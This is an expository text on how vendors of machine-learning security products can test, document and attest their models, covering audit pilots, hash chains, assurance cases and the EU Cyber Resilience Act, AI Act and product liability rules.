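Every party can test its own part properly and still miss a failure that appears when the parts are combined. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a model with 78 input features that reached an F1 score of 0.9992 on a public dataset. Vela and Pellicer then gave the model an alert from Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, about a real password-guessing attack. Such an alert reliably supplies only four of the 78 features, so the software filled the rest with zeros, and the model classified the attack as normal traffic. A smaller model, with five features that real evidence can supply, scored 0.9655 on the public dataset and recognised the attack.

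The same researchers had built the model and connected it to the alerts, so they could trace the mistake. If two companies had split this work, the developer could have blamed the integrator for supplying incomplete data, and the integrator could have replied that nobody had told it which fields were required. A developer should therefore give the integrator a list of required inputs and a rule for handling missing ones, and the contract should name the party that tests the connection.

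### A record that someone else can use

Suppose the vendor retrains the intrusion detector again, this time with more password-guessing attacks, and the new version passes the gate. This invented record would let an outsider reconstruct the decision to release it:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Product | Version 8.2, with the hash of the installation file |
| ML module | Hashes of the model file and feature-extraction code; threshold 0.87 |
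| Test data | 2,000 attacks, 20 additional slow password-guessing attacks and 100,000 harmless connections, all from January and February; hash of the collection; source and labeller of each item |
| Configuration | Default settings, with a hash of the settings file |
| Scenarios | 200 attacks from each of ten families, where each password-guessing attack makes at least 20 attempts in five minutes; the 20 slow attacks, counted separately; the load test; the fault-injection campaign |
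| Limits, set on 2 March | At least 1,880 attacks blocked, and 180 in each family; at most 120 harmless connections blocked |
| Results, 9 March | 1,940 attacks blocked (97.0%, with a 95% interval of 96.2% to 97.7%); password guessing, the weakest family, 184 of 200 (92.0%, 87.4% to 95.0%); 108 harmless connections blocked; all load and fault limits met |
| Repeated runs | Three, after a simulated server crashed; original logs kept |
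| Known failures | Missed all 20 of the additional slow attacks, which made fewer than 20 attempts in five minutes |
| Risk accepted by | The head of detection engineering, by name, on 11 March, because customers can lock accounts after repeated failures |
| Valid until | 30 June, or the next change to the model, the threshold or the log format |

The hashes identify exactly what the vendor tested, whereas a version number may not if someone replaces a model file without renaming it. The date of the limits shows that nobody relaxed them after seeing the results. The intervals show how uncertain the measured detection rates are. The password-guessing test passed its limit of 180, but the true detection rate could still be below 90%.

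The person who accepts a risk must have the authority to stop the release. If a junior tester signs because a manager wants to ship, the vendor's record doesn't show who made the decision. An expiry date matters because retraining, new attacks and changes at the customer all make a result less relevant. Outside laboratories could also use many of these fields, and AMTSO already asks testers in its draft to report margins of error.

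### What auditors and researchers found in practice

Auditors may find that such records no longer exist, or never did. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, tried an audit procedure on two machine-learning systems, neither a security product. They divided each system's development into stages, from setting requirements to deployment, and chose those they could usefully examine. They then inspected the documents, found out who was responsible for what, and selected questions about risk from a list based on European Commission guidelines.

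The first system recommended settings for a safety-related mechanical component, and engineers chose among the recommendations. It was close to market, but the auditors could not obtain the actual data and all the models from its development because some were no longer accessible. The system also did not log which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether they relied on it too much. The auditors recommended logging the choices and running trials in which the system shuffled its recommendations, to see whether engineers still picked the top one. An operations centre could run the same trial with old alerts to see whether its analysts question a detector's priorities. The auditors also asked the developers to document what performance they considered acceptable in different circumstances.

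The second system was the camera module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. If a patient's face shows pain during a rehabilitation exercise, the robot stops. GARMI was still a research project, and its developers had documented too little of their work on its data and models for a full audit. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that audits should begin early, because the causes of failures become harder to trace later.

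The pilots show that an audit can find missing records, but they did not measure whether either system became safer. Both systems came from members of the consortium that developed the procedure, so the auditors were not fully independent. Benbouzid and colleagues acknowledge that such audits rely heavily on the audited organisation's own specifications. If the vendor in the example had never considered slow password guessing, an auditor who only checked the product against its specification would miss the weakness. Auditors can add their own tests, but this makes audits harder to compare.

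Logs from everyday operation can fill some of the gaps between audits. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 public software projects on GitHub that showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or security. From 2,937 lines of code that write to a log, they sampled 340 and classified what each recorded:

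| What the line recorded | Share of sample |
| --- | --- |
| No metric, for example a debugging message | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

The researchers conclude that developers rarely log what an auditor of responsible AI would need. Their figures are weaker evidence that the information does not exist. A debugging message may be what an investigator needs after a crash, and one project they found saved its fairness measurements in a separate file instead of a log. Code on GitHub may also differ from the code in commercial security products.

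The researchers also proposed a logging framework and surveyed practitioners about it. All 22 respondents agreed that performance metrics are essential for an audit, and 18 agreed with logging how a system protects sensitive data. But the response rate was 0.8%, and people tend to say yes when asked whether they agree with a sensible practice. When asked what they logged themselves, 20 named performance metrics such as accuracy and only one named the speed of encryption.

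For security, the framework focuses on the method and speed of encryption, which would not explain why a scanner let a file through. To reconstruct that decision, an investigator needs the file's hash and score, the threshold, the model version, the rule that decided the case and the action the product took.

### What hash chains and signatures can prove

A vendor that expects a lawsuit has a reason to improve its old records. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible by including the hash of each entry in the next one. If r(n) is the content of entry n and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the program stores

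h(n) = H(h(n − 1), r(n)).

If someone changes entry 40 from 150 blocked attacks to 190, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see that these hashes no longer match the recorded ones.

An administrator who controls the whole log could change entry 40 and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the vendor can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as a customer or a timestamping service. The outside copy would also reveal whether someone had deleted the last few entries, which the chain alone cannot show.

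A *signed attestation* is a digitally signed statement, such as a record of which bench ran which test plan on which model, and with what result. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement has not changed since. The signature also links the statement to the owner of the secret key, unless someone else has obtained that key.

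Vela and Pellicer arrange these methods in four levels. The lowest is a plain log of who accessed the evidence. The next adds a hash chain, the third adds digital signatures, and the fourth uses a ledger shared among several parties so that no single administrator controls it. They cite reviews that found many proposals for such ledgers never got beyond a laboratory prototype. For most vendors, signatures and a copy of the latest hash kept outside the company seem enough, because the main danger is that the vendor alters its own records.

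However, a signed result can still be false. If a test's outcome varies between runs, a vendor can also repeat the test until the product passes, then truthfully attest to only the passing run. The test bench should therefore register the plan and number each run when it starts, so that abandoned runs are also recorded.

### A frozen model that had learned the wrong task

Vela and Pellicer's system, MODEXRE, analyses network evidence for investigations. In its laboratory mode, researchers train a model and certify it, which fixes its version and hash. In its formal mode, the software can apply the certified model to the evidence in a case but cannot retrain it. Each step, from reading the evidence to writing the report, adds the hashes of its input and output to a chain. Because the researchers train their models on public and synthetic data, they can show a court how they trained a model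 without revealing private evidence from other cases.

The software has 139 automated tests, which check its parts separately, run both modes from beginning to end, and simulate tampering with the chain of custody. Some exist because of earlier mistakes. One model, for example, scored 0.984 because timestamps revealed which recording an attack came from. Without the timestamps it scored 0.662, and a test now fails if anyone puts them back.

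On 6 August 2026, the researchers certified a model with an F1 score of 0.9932. It was supposed to distinguish types of attack, but the certification program had trained it only to separate normal traffic from anomalous traffic. Checking the hash would still have confirmed that a user had the certified version. The field for attack-type names in the model's record was empty, so a release gate that rejected incomplete records would have blocked the model.

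The researchers discovered the fault when they ran the software on a recording of traffic from their own computer. It classified all 111 events as malicious, although a manual check had found ordinary web connections. They corrected this fault in the training program and two others, then trained a model to distinguish 18 categories. The new model's F1 score was only 0.6214, but its task was much harder. It classified about 87% of the events in the recording as normal.

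The paper's account of this recording is not entirely consistent. It first describes all the traffic as legitimate, then says the corrected model found a host that was scanning the network. It also reports that the faulty software labelled 84 events as password guessing and 27 as port scans, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no model had learned to distinguish types of attack. One short recording is in any case weak evidence of the new model's accuracy, but the case is better evidence that a certified, unchanged model can score well despite the wrong training.

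Vela and Pellicer acknowledge that their chain has no signatures, so it can reveal a change but not prove who made it. No legal practitioner has evaluated the system, and no court has tested it.

### From a record to an argument

A test record contains results but not the reasons they justify a release. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, so that an auditor can challenge its assumptions and evidence. This argument is called an *assurance case*. Here is a short one for the invented detector.

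The claim is that, until 30 June, version 8.2 with default settings will block at least 85% of password-guessing attacks that make 20 or more attempts in five minutes.

To support its claim, the vendor argues that the test attacks resemble the ones customers will face and that the test used the same version and settings as customers do. The vendor also commits to withdrawing the claim if either condition changes.

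The detector blocked 184 of the 200 attacks in the test, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the block rate is 87.4%. The hashes of the tested and released files match.

**Rebuttal.** All 200 attacks came from four tools. If the detector recognises those tools rather than password guessing in general, the vendor has in effect run four tests, and a customer attacked with a different tool may have little protection.

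The vendor could answer the rebuttal by running attacks with several tools that it did not use in training. Until then, it should limit the claim to the four tools. Writing the case also prevents exaggeration. The interval does not support a claim of "at least 90%", though a salesperson might consider that a cautious rounding of the measured 92%. The claim also excludes slow password guessing, so customers can see that they need another defence against that attack.

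### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns some of these good practices into legal duties. It covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, and it classes most security products as "important", which means they face stricter checks.

| Product | Class | Who checks that it complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware scanner | I | The vendor, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
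| SIEM system, which collects and analyses security data from many sources | I | The same |
| Firewall, intrusion detector or intrusion-prevention system | II | An outside body, or a European certification scheme |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes these categories in more detail and counts anti-spam gateways as firewalls. The core function of the whole product determines its class, so a router with a small malware-detection model is still classed as a router. AI firewalls may count as application firewalls, but this is an interpretation because the regulation does not mention them.

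The Act also covers a vendor's own cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. This would normally include the cloud models that a malware scanner uses. A mail filter sold only as an online service probably falls under a separate EU directive on network security instead.

Before selling a product, the vendor must compile a technical file that contains a risk assessment and reports of the tests that show compliance. It must keep the file for at least ten years, or for the whole support period if that is longer. It must also take due care when it uses other developers' components, including free open-source ones, and report any vulnerability it finds in a component to its maintainer. A vendor that builds a free open-source model into a product has duties under the Act even if the model's developer has none. By signing the EU declaration of conformity, the vendor assumes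 responsibility for the product's compliance, so a regulator can hold it responsible, although contracts may still determine which company bears the cost.

The Act does not set a minimum detection rate. Its requirements mainly concern the security of the product itself. For example, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its basic functions must remain available after an incident. The requirements do not specify whether a detector that attackers can evade has an exploitable vulnerability. A repeatable bypass like the one in Cylance's scanner fits that term better than an ordinary missed file does.

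Another difficulty is that frequent retraining can require repeated approval. If an outside body has examined a type of product, the vendor must report changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval for them. The vendor can instead have the body approve and periodically audit the vendor's quality system, including its test procedures. This is probably more practical for a vendor that retrains every week.

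Vendors have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before the December date fall under those other duties only if the vendor substantially modifies them later. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the security requirements, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

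### The AI Act, product liability and US law

The detailed rules on records in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply mainly to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Such a system must log events automatically and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

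Most malware scanners and intrusion detectors are unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act classes safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A security product could still be high-risk if it is used, for example, to evaluate employees' behaviour at work or to help the police judge whether evidence is reliable. Vela and Pellicer argue that an intrusion detector is high-risk if its output may be used in disciplinary or court proceedings. That seems too broad, because the classification depends on what the system is intended for, and almost any log can end up in court.

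If a product falls under both laws, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The vendor has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes test records important in compensation claims. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

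These rules help individuals rather than companies. They cover death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. A family that lost its photographs to ransomware could try to claim against the maker of its scanner, though it would still have to show that the scanner was defective. An airline could not use the directive to recover the cost of cancelled flights.

The United States has no general federal requirement for a technical file like the one EU law requires. Test records are more likely to emerge when one company sues another, as Delta's case against CrowdStrike may show. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert witness to be as reliable as expert testimony must be. A committee approved the proposal in June 2025, according to Vela and Pellicer, but that did not put it into force. A documented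 error rate would help a detector's output meet the standard for admission in court, but the rule would not require vendors to test their products.

### Paperwork, legal shields and help for attackers

A vendor can fill in every field of a test record without learning anything about its product. This is more likely when employees write records only for an annual audit. One remedy is a release gate that blocks any version whose record is incomplete or has expired. Another is for auditors to pick old entries at random and ask the vendor to reproduce the results. If a fifth of the entries in a large log are false, five random checks have a 67% chance of including at least one false entry, and 20 checks have a 99% chance.

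A vendor might also cite a thick file of test reports in its legal defence, arguing that it did everything anyone could expect. The file can support or defeat that argument. The invented record would show that the vendor knew about slow password guessing on 11 March, so it could not later call such an attack unforeseeable. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the vendor takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration.

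Vendors have a reason not to look for weaknesses, because the results could be used as evidence against them. A vendor that never tests slow password guessing has no embarrassing result to disclose. A list of scenarios makes such omissions easier to spot, and the Act requires regular security tests. But no regulation can name every test a careful vendor should run, so these measures solve only part of the problem. Courts and customers could help by treating vendors less harshly for weaknesses they disclosed promptly than for weaknesses they avoided discovering.

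The same entry would also help attackers, who would learn to make fewer than 20 attempts in five minutes. If the vendor keeps it secret, however, customers would not know to lock accounts after repeated failures. Attackers can find a weakness this simple by experimenting with a purchased copy, so secrecy would probably harm customers more. However, a vendor has good reason to withhold information that is hard to discover, such as the secret key that protects Gmail's file-type router.

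Vendors can give different readers different parts of the record. The public could see the scenarios, limits, results and expiry date. Customers could also see the known failures and how to protect themselves, while auditors and regulators could examine the samples and the model in confidence. The Cyber Resilience Act partly follows this approach. It requires vendors to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks, and in justified cases it allows them to delay publishing details of a fixed vulnerability until users have been able to install the fix. Authorities must protect trade secrets. Except for required disclosures to the authorities, an outside body that examines a product for certification may release its report only with the manufacturer's agreement, so a buyer who wants to read the report should ask for it in the contract.

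A vendor can also commit to a list of known failures without revealing it. The vendor adds a long random number to the list, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess, and publishes a hash of the two together. If a dispute arises later, the vendor gives the court the list and the number, and the court checks that they produce the published hash.
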